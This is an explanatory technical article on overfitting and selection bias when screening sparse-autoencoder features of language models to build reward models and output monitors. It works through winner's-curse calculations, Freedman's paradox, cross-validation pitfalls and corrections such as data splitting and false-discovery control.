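# Overfitting and selection bias when picking internal features for reward models

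## How internal features are turned into rewards and monitors

A reward model scores a language model's responses, giving higher scores to those people tend to prefer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and to filter training data. A monitor runs alongside a language model in use and flags concerning outputs, such as toxic text or invented facts. Developers usually build both by fitting a large neural network to human judgements. Another approach, which uses fewer resources and is easier to interpret, starts from quantities that a language model already computes internally, called features, and keeps the ones that correlate with those judgements.

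A language model can have tens of thousands of features per layer, but there are often only a few thousand labelled judgements to score them against. A researcher who scores every feature and keeps the best will keep some that did well partly by luck, which inflates their measured scores. Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. How much it matters for a reward or monitor depends on what its builder claims about it and which data they used to check the claim.

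### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, which has 4,096 entries in the open model Qwen3-8B. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors, or sometimes a single unit. Researchers can measure how strongly a feature is present in each text as a number. Ideally, this number tracks something a person could name, such as politeness, refusal or the French language.

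A researcher who knows in advance what to look for can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's open model Gemma-3-12B to serve as a monitor, marking claims that the model had probably invented. They trained further probes, built in much the same way, to grade the model's attempts at retracting or correcting those claims, and used the grades as the reward in training.

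A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no target concept. Researchers turned to SAEs because single units rarely match single concepts. As Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, a model can represent more features than its activation vector has entries by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which works tolerably well if each feature is rarely present. The field calls this superposition. An SAE tries to undo it with a small network that rewrites an activation vector $z$ in two steps. The encoder computes a much longer list of numbers:

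$$f(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e)$$

Here ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of $z$ by adding up fixed directions $d_i$, one for each of the $M$ features:

$$\hat z = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(z)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(z) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to describe each vector with only a few active features. The number $f_i(z)$ is the activation of feature $i$, the vector $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and a feature "fires" when its activation is above zero. Some SAEs enforce sparsity more directly by keeping the $k$ largest activations and zeroing the rest. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs that the Qwen team released for its own models, uses a $k$ of 50 or 100.

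These sets of features, called dictionaries, are large. *Qwen-Scope* offers 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares open suites whose dictionaries have 16,000 to 256,000 features. With about 64,000 features at each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, a search of the whole model covers about 2.3 million candidates.

An SAE can be trained without human preference data. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), for example, trained the SAE in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* on 50 million sequences of general web text. A dictionary trained this way cannot have overfitted to preference labels, because its training data contained none. Overfitting to those labels becomes possible when someone uses them to rank the features.

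### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) defines a preference dataset as a collection of prompts, each with two candidate responses and a label that records which one the judge preferred. The judge is usually a person but can be another model. A feature can show a relation to preference only if it differs between the two responses. For example, if both responses are equally formal in every pair, the data contain no information about whether the judge prefers formality.

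To turn comparisons into a score, most builders use a formula from the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r_\theta$ for the reward model with parameters $\theta$. Then

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

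and training minimises the average of the negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset $\mathcal D$:

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

If two responses to a prompt have the same reward, the judge is equally likely to prefer either one. If their rewards differ by 1, the judge has a 73% chance of preferring the response with the higher reward, and if they differ by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

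A conventional reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the feature-based version of Zhang and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of feature activations, $r = \sum_i w_i f_i$, so a reader can trace any score back to the features that produced it. Their design gives every feature in the dictionary a weight. Many other designs first select a subset of the features, and most of the overfitting and selection bias starts with that selection.

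### The screening recipe

Screening means scoring every candidate feature against the labels and keeping the highest scorers. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) picks features for its reward model in roughly this way, using chosen and rejected responses, and *Qwen-Scope* does so for its toxicity monitor, using toxic and clean texts.

1. Pick a model, a layer and a dictionary, and run all the labelled texts through them. Each text has many tokens, so the researcher also needs a rule for getting one number per feature per text. Liu and colleagues read the final token, whereas the *Qwen-Scope* monitor counts a feature as firing if it is active anywhere in the text.
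2. Compute a score for each feature. A common one is the difference in firing rate, $\Delta_j = p_c - p_r$, where $p_c$ is the share of chosen responses on which feature $j$ fires and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. Others are the difference in mean activation, the correlation with the label, and the feature's weight in a probe or regression.
3. Rank the features and keep the top $K$.
4. Fit a small scoring head, which turns the $K$ readings into one number. This can be a small neural network, or a rule as bare as "flag the text if any selected feature fires".
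5. Report how often the finished tool agrees with the labels.

The scores in step 2 are more similar than they look. With equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, the correlation between firing and the label is $\Delta_j / \big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$, where $p$ is the overall firing rate. A feature that fires on 30% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses has a correlation of about 0.12. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compared the top 100 features under three scores (a standardised difference in means, a measure of ranking accuracy and a ratio of firing frequencies) and found substantial overlap between all pairs. This agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations, because all three scores are computed from the same labels and share their noise.

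Step 3 is the most obvious choice driven by data, but builders can also try several options for the layer, the dictionary and its width, the firing threshold, the score, $K$, the head's loss function and the saved version of the model (the checkpoint), and keep what works best. Liu and colleagues chose the layer, $K$ and the loss by comparing accuracies. Movva and colleagues settled on a dictionary of only 32 features partly because larger ones barely improved the prediction of preferences. Some builders make such choices without consulting the labels. For example, Marks and colleagues chose the five layers whose parameters had changed most during fine-tuning, so label noise could not directly affect the choice.

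The bias from these choices adds up. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) demonstrates that one decision may introduce negligible bias, while a series of them is likely to compound it. Most of the exaggeration probably comes from ranking the features, because each selected feature is chosen from tens of thousands of candidates and a layer from only three or thirty-odd. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) finds that when several models compete on shared data, the optimism builds up early and becomes negligible once a clear leader has emerged. That may well hold for a choice between three layers, but it is a poor description of a cut-off at rank 128 in a dictionary of 64,000 features, where the features on either side of that rank are nearly tied.

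### Data splits and the two errors

The usual defence is to divide the labelled data by use. Researchers fit the tool's parameters on training data, and for a screened tool they must also rank the features on that data. They use validation data to compare versions of the tool, for instance at different layers or values of $K$. They keep held-out data out of every choice and use it only to measure how well the finished tool performs.

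Evaluation data becomes validation data when it is used to choose between options. For its monitor, *Qwen-Scope* used 4,000 labelled texts per language to find features and kept another 1,000 for evaluation. It ranked the features without those 1,000 texts. But the best score it reports is the highest evaluation score across layers, so for that number the 1,000 texts served as validation data. The resulting bias is probably small, since there are only a few dozen layers. *Qwen-Scope* also tested a rule that picks the layer using only the 4,000 texts, which keeps the evaluation texts out of the choice.

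Cross-validation, which rotates the data through the training and testing roles, does not protect a researcher who has already ranked the features on all of the data. The textbook section *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that when features are selected outside this rotation, cross-validation cannot measure the effect of sample-to-sample variation in the selection.

Two separate errors can follow from a screen. Overfitting is a fault in the tool: it has fitted noise, and it is worse than a tool the builder could have had. Selection bias, in the sense used here, is a fault in the estimate: the reported quality is too high. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that overfitting can occur in choosing between models as well as in fitting each one. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive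 methods for model selection* (2015) puts the distinction in one line of algebra. Let the estimated quality of candidate $\ell$ be

$$g_\ell = u_\ell + e_\ell$$

where $u_\ell$ is its true quality and $e_\ell$ an error that averages zero for every candidate. Whoever picks the largest $g$ favours candidates with a large $u$ and also candidates with a lucky $e$. The winner's estimate is therefore too high on average, which is selection bias, and the winner may not have the largest $u$, which is overfitting in the selection.

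Testing the selected features on fresh data corrects the estimate of how well they perform, but it doesn't improve the selection. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes that a further level of cross-validation can give an unbiased estimate for a selected model even when the selection is poor. Choosing better features requires scores with less noise or fewer candidates.

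### Three claims that a screen can support

After finishing the recipe, a builder might claim that a particular feature is related to preference, that the relation is as strong as the screen measured, or that the finished tool predicts preferences on new data with a certain accuracy. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

A confound, like chance, can make a feature look falsely promising. It is a property related to both the feature and the label that explains their correlation. Length is a commonly suspected confound. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that some features may look preferred merely because chosen responses are longer and so give features more opportunity to fire. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the 1,000 high-reward texts used to analyze 16,384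 features were longer than the 1,000 low-reward ones. More data of the same kind will not expose a confound, because the correlation is real. Movva and colleagues therefore hold the difference in word count constant when they estimate each feature's effect, but they say they still cannot be sure their features cause anyone's preference.

A small invented example shows how chance alone can make a feature's measured rate differ from its true rate. Suppose a researcher has 100 preference pairs and 1,000 features, and notes which response in each pair has the higher activation of each feature. The researcher keeps two features after screening. Feature A is higher on the chosen response in 76 of the 100 pairs, and feature B in 66. Across all pairs of this kind, however, A's true rate is 70%, and B's is 50% because B is a null feature, meaning it has no relation to the label. Among a thousand null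 features, about one will do as well as B by chance.

The researcher now fits a head that weights each feature by the log-odds of its measured rate, which gives A a weight of 1.15 and B a weight of 0.66. Because A's weight is larger, the head always picks the response that A points to, even when B points to the other one. It is right 70% of the time, and a test on 2,000 new pairs will measure that accuracy to within about two points. The reported accuracy is therefore correct, even though B has no relation to preference and the screen overstated the strength of both features.

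This matters only to a builder who uses the size of the score, not just which response wins. When A and B agree, the head gives the response they favor an 86% chance of being preferred. When they disagree, it gives A's response 62%. If B is also unrelated to A, the true figure is 70% in both cases. The score also rises whenever B does, so a developer who trained another model on it would be rewarding responses for a property that the judges do not care about.

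## Theory: how much screening inflates apparent validity

Feature B in the example above was one lucky null feature among a thousand. Real screens often start from larger dictionaries and keep hundreds of features. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 preference pairs and 16,384 features, all null, and keeps the 256 features that correlate most strongly with the labels. These sizes are realistic. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* describes a dictionary of this width, and Liu and colleagues trained on about 1,000 labelled examples and kept 256 features, 128 for each side of the preference.

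### A dictionary with no signal

List the two responses of each pair in random order. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the judge preferred the first response in pair $i$ and $-1$ if the judge preferred the second. Let $x_{ij}$ be the activation of feature $j$ on the first response minus its activation on the second, rescaled to have variance 1. The measured correlation over $n$ pairs is then

$$r_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\,y_i$$

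For a null feature, each product averages zero and has variance 1, so $r_j$ averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.032 with 1,000 pairs. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) quotes the exact result that, for normally distributed data, the squared correlation follows a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$, which also gives 0.032. The label here takes only two values, but this matters little because, as *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) proves, the largest null correlation among independent normal features has the same limiting distribution whatever the distribution of the label.

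The correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.032, but there are 16,384 of them. By chance, about 819 (5%) will pass a conventional significance test at $p<0.05$, which requires a correlation of at least 0.062 in either direction. The largest will be a little over four standard deviations from zero, at about 0.13.

The top 256 are one sixty-fourth of the dictionary. To find their average, write $\phi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and distribution function of the standard normal, $m$ for the number of candidates and $K$ for the number kept. The cut-off $t$, in standard deviations, solves $2(1-\Phi(t)) = K/m$, and the average size of the correlations beyond it is

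$$\bar r = \frac{c}{\sqrt n}, \qquad c = \frac{2\,\phi(t)}{K/m}$$

Here $t$ is 2.42 and $c$ is 2.75. The weakest feature the researcher keeps therefore has a measured correlation of about 0.0765, and the average measured correlation among the kept features is 0.087, although their true average is zero.

### From weak correlations to 92% accuracy

A correlation of 0.087 would impress nobody by itself. The damage comes from adding the features up. Suppose the researcher skips any fitting and scores each pair with an equal-weight sum, giving each feature a positive or negative sign to match its measured correlation:

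$$S_i = \sum_{j\in\text{kept}} \operatorname{sign}(r_j)\,x_{ij}$$

The score picks the right response whenever $y_iS_i$ is positive. Over the 1,000 pairs used for screening, the average of $y_iS_i$ is the sum of the 256 absolute correlations, $K\bar r$, or about 22. If the features are independent of one another, the variance of the sum is about $K$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt K$, or 16. The lucky correlations all point the same way and add in proportion to $K$, while the rest of the noise partly cancels and grows only with $\sqrt K$. This gives

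$$\text{apparent accuracy} \approx \Phi\big(\sqrt K\,\bar r\big) = \Phi\big(c\sqrt{K/n}\big)$$

In the example this is $\Phi(1.39)$, or 92%. The correlation between the score and the labels is $\sqrt K\bar r/\sqrt{1+K\bar r^2}$, or 0.81. On new pairs the same score is right half the time, because none of the 256 features is related to preference.

The second form of the formula shows what drives the inflation. It depends mainly on the number of features kept per labelled pair. The size of the dictionary enters only through $c$, which grows slowly. If the researcher screened all 2.3 million features of Qwen3-8B instead of 16,384, $c$ would rise from 2.75 to 4.1 and the apparent accuracy from 92% to 98%. More labels help faster:

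| Preference pairs | Standard deviation of a null correlation | Largest of 16,384 | Average of top 256 | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.13 | 0.087 | 92% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 67% | 50% |
| 80,000 | 0.0035 | 0.015 | 0.0097 | 56% | 50% |

With 80,000 pairs, the apparent accuracy of pure noise is too low to be mistaken for that of a good reward model, but reducing it to 51% would take about three million pairs.

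The approximation assumes that each feature is only weakly correlated with the label, that there are enough features for their sum to be roughly normal, and that the features are independent. Independence is the doubtful assumption, since SAE features often overlap. If the kept features, after the sign changes, have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the variance of the sum is $K(1+(K-1)\rho)$ instead of $K$. A $\rho$ of just 0.01 lowers the apparent accuracy from 92% to about 77%.

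Overlap between features affects the ranking itself much less. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) simulated 1,000 null variables, once with all of them independent and once with 500 correlated at 0.8. The largest spurious correlations looked similar in both cases.

A fitted head can also do better on the screening data than an equal-weight sum, because fitting adjusts its weights to the noise. Fan and colleagues derived the distribution of the highest correlation that a weighted combination of $s$ out of $p$ variables can reach with an outcome unrelated to all of them. They argue that a fit is hard to call genuine unless its correlation exceeds the 90th or 95th percentile of that distribution. In their example, with 90 people and 47,292 candidate variables, the predictions of a model using 25 selected variables had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. They call this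 fit remarkable but ask whether it is better than a spurious one.

### Freedman's paradox

A significance test on the selected features fails if it uses the same data that was used to select them, and the statistician David Freedman showed why in 1983. He generated 100 cases with 50 predictors and an outcome, all of them independent random numbers. He then fitted a regression, dropped the weak predictors and fitted it again.

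Freedman ran the simulation ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, ran it 1,000 times, keeping the predictors with $p$-values below 0.25. The share of variance explained fell from 0.50 to 0.31, as expected with fewer predictors. But the average $F$ statistic, which tests whether the predictors as a group explain anything, rose from 1.05 to 3.28, and its average $p$-value fell from 0.50 to 0.011. The test before screening accounted for all 50 predictors, while the test after screening accounted for only the dozen or so that survived, as though the researcher had never looked at the others. Freedman concluded that uncritical use of standard methods produces "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power" (quoted in Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009, *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*).

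Confidence intervals fail in the same way. Lukacs and colleagues generated 40 cases with 20 null predictors and used a stepwise procedure to choose among them. The nominal 95% intervals for the chosen predictors contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time.

### How cross-validation can miss the error

Cross-validation cannot catch this error if the researcher has already ranked the features on all of the data. In the running example, suppose the researcher screens the features on all 1,000 pairs, keeps 256, and only then divides the pairs into ten folds, training the scoring head on nine and testing it on the tenth. The kept features have high correlations over all 1,000 pairs, averaging 0.087, and a random tenth of the pairs will show the same average. An equal-weight head will therefore score about 92% in every fold.

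The remedy is to repeat the screen inside each fold. The researcher ranks the features on 900 pairs, keeps the top 256, trains the head on the same 900 pairs and tests it on the remaining 100. The chosen features have an average correlation of 0.092 in the 900 pairs and zero in the other 100, so the accuracy comes out within about two points of 50%. Each fold will keep a different set of features, which is fine because the procedure estimates how well the whole method works, including the screen.

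Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation* demonstrates this with 200 simulated patients, 1,000 random "genes" and a diagnosis decided by coin flip. Selecting the 20 most significant genes using all the data and then cross-validating a logistic regression gave an error rate of 3%. Repeating the selection within each fold gave close to 50%. The 3% looks too low for this design, since the approximation above puts the error nearer 20%, but either figure would be badly misleading because the true error rate is 50%.

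Screening can also make plots misleading. *A Case Study* describes a researcher who had 150 samples and about 10,000 predictors, and whose properly cross-validated accuracy was just under 60%. The researcher then kept the 300 predictors with the best $t$-tests and plotted the samples along the two main directions of variation. The two classes separated almost perfectly. The same procedure separated the classes almost perfectly on random numbers too. With twice as many features as samples, the approximation gives an apparent accuracy above 99.9%.

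A separate holdout set also overstates validity if it has any part in the screen. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 null variables, 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. The analyst keeps a variable only if its correlation has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in both. An equal-weight vote of the 500 strongest of these variables scores over 63% on both sets, and the approximation also gives 63%. On fresh data, the classifier performs at chance.

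### Weak but real features

Real dictionaries presumably contain some features that track preference. Screening can correctly detect this relation but still give a wrong estimate of its strength.

Consider a feature with a true correlation of 0.05. Its measured correlation varies around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.032, and the researcher keeps it only if it lands above the cut-off of 0.0765. Any measurement that gets it through is therefore an overestimate of at least half. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give the exact size of the bias. For an estimate with standard error $\text{se}$, a true effect of $\theta$ standard errors and a cut-off of $t$ standard errors, the average overestimate of the effect's magnitude is $\text{se}\cdot g(\theta,t)$, where

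$$g(\theta,t) = \frac{\phi(t-\theta)+\phi(t+\theta)-2\theta\,(1-\Phi(t+\theta))}{2-\Phi(t-\theta)-\Phi(t+\theta)}$$

With $\theta = 1.58$ and $t = 2.42$, $g$ is about 1.4. The overestimate is 0.044, so the average reported correlation is 0.094, nearly twice the truth. The same formula gives the figures for other true strengths:

| True correlation | Chance of passing the screen | Average measured correlation if it passes | Share of 95% intervals containing the truth, if it passes |
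|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.087 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 0.089 | 32% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.094 | 88% |
| 0.10 | 77% | 0.112 | 97% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 0.151 | 96% |

The third column barely changes between a null feature and one with a true correlation of 0.05, so a reader cannot tell from the measured correlations which of the weaker selected features are real. Selection hardly inflates the correlations of strong features. Van Zwet and Cator prove that, in general, the relative exaggeration shrinks as the true effect grows compared with its standard error.

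They also prove that this exaggeration grows as the cut-off gets stricter, so a cut-off that keeps out more null features also inflates the measured correlations of the real features that pass. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, would raise the cut-off here to about 0.148 and keep out nearly all null features. A feature with a true correlation of 0.05 would then pass about one time in a thousand, and when it did, its measured correlation would average 0.16. Lukacs and colleagues saw similar exaggeration in a small simulated dataset, where stepwise selection produced an average estimate of 0.168 for a true effect of 0.05.

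*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of the "winner's curse". One is the gap between the winner's estimate and the winner's own true value, which is the selection bias calculated here. The other is the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option available.

A screen can also pick the wrong features. Suppose 100 of the 16,384 features have a true correlation of 0.05, the rest are null, and all are independent. With 1,000 pairs, the top 256 will contain about 19 of the real features and 237 null ones. The equal-weight score will appear about 92% accurate on those pairs but will be right only 52% of the time on new ones. A researcher who knew which 100 features were real could reach 69%. The screen thus produces both errors from the previous section: a poor score and an inflated estimate of its accuracy.

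With 80,000 pairs, the same screen selects all 100 real features and fills the other 156 places with null ones. The tool's apparent accuracy is 66% and its true accuracy is 62%, so the estimate is now only four points too high. But the tool is seven points less accurate than the best equal-weight one, because the researcher kept 256 features when only 100 were real.

Label noise makes a screen of a given size less reliable. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, every true correlation is halved, while the spread of the null correlations stays at 0.032. A feature with a correlation of 0.10 under clean labels then has a correlation of 0.05. Its chance of passing the screen drops from 77% to 20%, and when it fails, a null feature takes its place.

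### Rare and common features

The calculations so far put every feature on the same scale. Many screens, including that of Liu and colleagues, instead rank by the raw difference in firing rate, and the noise in that difference depends on how often a feature fires. For a null feature with firing rate $p$, measured on $n$ chosen and $n$ rejected responses, the standard deviation of the difference is roughly

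$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This treats the responses as independent. With 1,000 pairs, it is 2.2 percentage points for a feature that fires on half of all responses and 0.45 points for one that fires on 1%.

A rare feature that is active on 2% of chosen responses and never on a rejected one is perfectly informative when it fires. Its difference in firing rate is 2 points, which is more than four standard deviations from zero. But 37% of null features that fire on half of all responses will show a difference of at least 2 points by chance. A ranking by raw difference will therefore place the rare feature below thousands of these common features if the dictionary has enough of them.

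Political scientists ran into this problem when looking for partisan words. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared each word's share of Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate. Some results made sense, with Republicans talking more about babies and Democrats more about women. But "to" topped the Democratic list and "the" topped the Republican one. Common words have the largest sampling variation, so they produce the largest differences by chance.

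Monroe and colleagues argue that the usual fix, deleting a list of function words, misdiagnoses the problem. It removes "her", which almost certainly carries political meaning in a debate on abortion, and ranks "Senate" higher, though that word is merely frequent. Deleting SAE features that fire on most texts would carry the same risk. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, screened features for sentiment with a method designed to limit false discoveries, and the ten strongest included one that fired on 74% of texts and another on 5%.

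Ranking by correlation removes most of the bias towards common features, but a very rare feature still cannot rank highly. If a feature separates the two responses in only $k$ of $n$ pairs, its correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 pairs, a feature needs at least six such pairs, all pointing the same way, to reach a cut-off of 0.0765.

Ranking by the ratio of firing rates has the opposite fault. If a null feature fires on just five responses, there is a one in sixteen chance that all five are on the same side. Its ratio is then infinite or zero, which puts it at one end of the list.

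### Repeated prompts and annotators

A dataset of 1,000 labels may hold much less information than 1,000 independent pairs would. Researchers often collect several labels for the same pair, several pairs for the same prompt, and hundreds of labels from the same annotator. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the two extremes for grouped test questions: if scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, grouping makes no difference. Between them, statisticians use the design effect. For groups of size $b$ whose members have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another,

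$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 1,000 labels come from 200 pairs, each judged by five people, and labels on the same pair have a correlation of 0.5. Each feature has the same value for all five labels on a pair, so the design effect is 3 and the effective sample size is 333. The standard deviation of a null correlation rises from 0.032 to 0.055. A researcher who tests each feature as if the 1,000 labels were independent will find about 4,200 "significant" features instead of 819, and the top 256 will have an average correlation of 0.15.

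When annotators have consistent tastes, more labels from the same people reduce sampling error only up to a limit. Suppose a feature tracks bullet points, and people's tastes for bullet points average to zero across the population. If 20 annotators each judge 50 pairs, and the products $x_{ij}y_i$ for this feature have a correlation of 0.05 within each annotator, the effective sample size is 290. It can never exceed 400, however many more pairs these 20 people judge. They may happen to like bullet points more than most people do, and only labels from new annotators can show this.

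Ignoring such groups is a common mistake. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found that 12% of the papers had treated dependent measurements as independent and another 36% may have done so.

The standard fix is to compute standard errors that account for the groups, which for preference data means grouping by both prompt and annotator. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) did something similar for 116 survey questions answered by up to 2,700 simulated profiles, grouping by question and profile. The large effects of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age were no longer statistically significant. This fix needs a reasonable number of groups, though. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that confidence intervals based on these standard errors can fail on small datasets, so 20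 annotators may be too few.

### A bound that covers informal choices

All of these calculations assume a clear rule, such as keeping the top 256. Researchers also look at plots, drop features that seem odd and try another layer when the first disappoints. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound that covers such choices. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ now stand for the estimates a researcher could report, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ for their true values, and $T$ for the one the researcher chooses. If the noise in each estimate has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

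$$\big|\mathbb E[\phi_T-\mu_T]\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}$$

The mutual information $I(T;\phi)$ between the choice and the estimates measures how much the choice depends on the observed values. If the researcher chooses in advance or on separate data, both the mutual information and the bias are zero. If the researcher picks the largest of $m$ independent null estimates, the mutual information is $\log m$. For an average over the top $K$, the bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(m/K)}$.

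In the running example, each feature can be selected with either sign, so there are 32,768 candidates. The upper bound is fairly tight here. It is 0.144 for the largest correlation, which actually averages 0.13, and 0.099 for the average of the top 256, which is actually 0.087.

The bound also explains why some ways of selecting features add little bias. Russo and Zou show that picking the variables with the largest variance adds no bias to their estimated means when the data are normal, because the sample mean and variance are then independent. By similar reasoning, a researcher can usually filter features by their overall activity without adding much bias, provided the filter doesn't use the preference labels. Enkhbayar cut 32,768 features to the 512 most active in this way before testing any of them, although such a filter can remove rare but important features. Strong signals also reduce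 the bias, because a feature far ahead of the rest is selected in almost every sample.

Russo and Zou illustrate informal screening with two invented analysts, Alice and Bob, who have the same data on 1,000 people: 2,000 gene measurements and body weight at three times. Alice decides beforehand to study the weight change between the first and third times, and reports the gene most correlated with it. Bob first plots the average gene activity, sees a jump between the second and third times, and decides to study that change. He then drops the less active half of the genes and reports the most correlated of the remaining 1,000.

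Bob computed half as many correlations as Alice, but depending on the data, he could have computed any of 6,000. The upper bound on his bias is 3.7 standard deviations if we count only the 1,000 he computed, and 4.2 if we count all 6,000. His true bias may well be lower, since a plot of average activity reveals little about which gene happens to correlate with weight.

The same reasoning applies to a researcher who inspects the features after ranking them. *SAFER* (2025) selects features whose activations differ most between chosen and rejected responses, asks GPT-4o to rate how relevant each is to safety, and keeps those with the top rating. If the ratings don't depend on the preference labels, the rating step adds little bias and may remove some null features, but it doesn't correct the measured differences of the remaining features. A null feature that fires on text about weapons could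 easily pass both steps.

Trying other layers can add more bias because the researcher uses the labels again. If the researcher screens 36 layers with 16,384 features each and reports the best feature overall, the upper bound on its bias rises from 0.144 to 0.167. The increase is the same even if the researcher reports only the winning layer.

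## Theory: statistical methods that correct for selection

A screen inflates correlations because the researcher uses the same labels to choose features and to estimate their correlations. Some corrections change which features the researcher keeps, while others adjust only the estimates for the kept features. SAE features are awkward for most of these methods because they are zero on most texts, they overlap, and the dictionary usually has more features than the dataset has labels.

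For comparison, we use the running example of 1,000 preference pairs, 16,384 features, and a screen that keeps the top 256, whose measured correlations are all at least 0.0765. Suppose one of the kept features has a measured correlation of 0.094. Features with a true correlation of 0.05 that pass the screen have this measured correlation on average, but many null features score as high.

### Splitting the data

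The simplest correction is to select features on some pairs and measure their correlations on others. The researcher divides the 1,000 pairs at random, ranks the features on the first 500, keeps the top 256, and recomputes their correlations on the other 500. Chance in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the new estimates are unbiased and ordinary confidence intervals are valid. This holds whatever the researcher did with the first half, including looking at plots and trying several layers.

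Data splitting works well for SAE features because it doesn't depend on how sparse they are or how much they overlap. The halves must be independent, so all labels for a prompt should go into the same half, and ideally all labels from an annotator should too.

Splitting the data makes the estimates noisier. The standard deviation of a null correlation rises from 0.032 in the full sample to 0.045 in each half. The chance of passing the screen falls from 77% to 43% for a feature with a true correlation of 0.10, and from 20% to 10% for one with a true correlation of 0.05. The 95% interval from the second half extends 0.088 in each direction, which is more than the 0.05 correlation being estimated.

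Data fission, proposed by Leiner and colleagues in 2023, splits each observation instead of the dataset. In a simple version, the researcher draws a random number $w_i$ with mean 0 and variance 1 for each pair, screens the features against $y_i + w_i$, and then estimates the correlations of the selected features using $y_i - w_i$. The two versions of the label are uncorrelated, because

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_i+w_i,\;y_i-w_i) = \operatorname{Var}(y_i)-\operatorname{Var}(w_i) = 0$$

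If the labels and the noise were both normal, the two versions would be fully independent. Preference labels take only two values, but a correlation averages over many pairs, so the normal approximation is good for common features. Each stage has the same noise as with an even split, but every pair contributes to both stages. With ordinary splitting, a feature that separates the responses in only six pairs could easily have five of them in one half. But the normal approximation is worst for such rare features. Leiner and colleagues give an exact method for two-valued data, which screens features using randomly flipped labels and then models the original labels given the flipped ones.

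### Limiting false discoveries

A researcher who wants to use all the labels for screening can make the cut-off stricter instead. The Bonferroni correction sets the cut-off at about 0.148 in the running example and guarantees at most a 5% chance of keeping any null features, no matter how the features depend on one another.

If 100 of the 16,384 features have a true correlation of 0.10 and the rest are null, Bonferroni finds about 7 of the 100. It has almost no chance of detecting rare features. If a feature separates the two responses in only $k$ pairs, the smallest $p$-value it can get from an exact test is $2^{1-k}$, so it needs at least 20 such pairs, all in the same direction, to pass the Bonferroni threshold.

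Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less demanding goal in 1995. Their procedure limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of null features among those selected. To keep it at or below a target $q$, the researcher

1. computes a $p$-value for each of the $m$ features and sorts them from smallest to largest,
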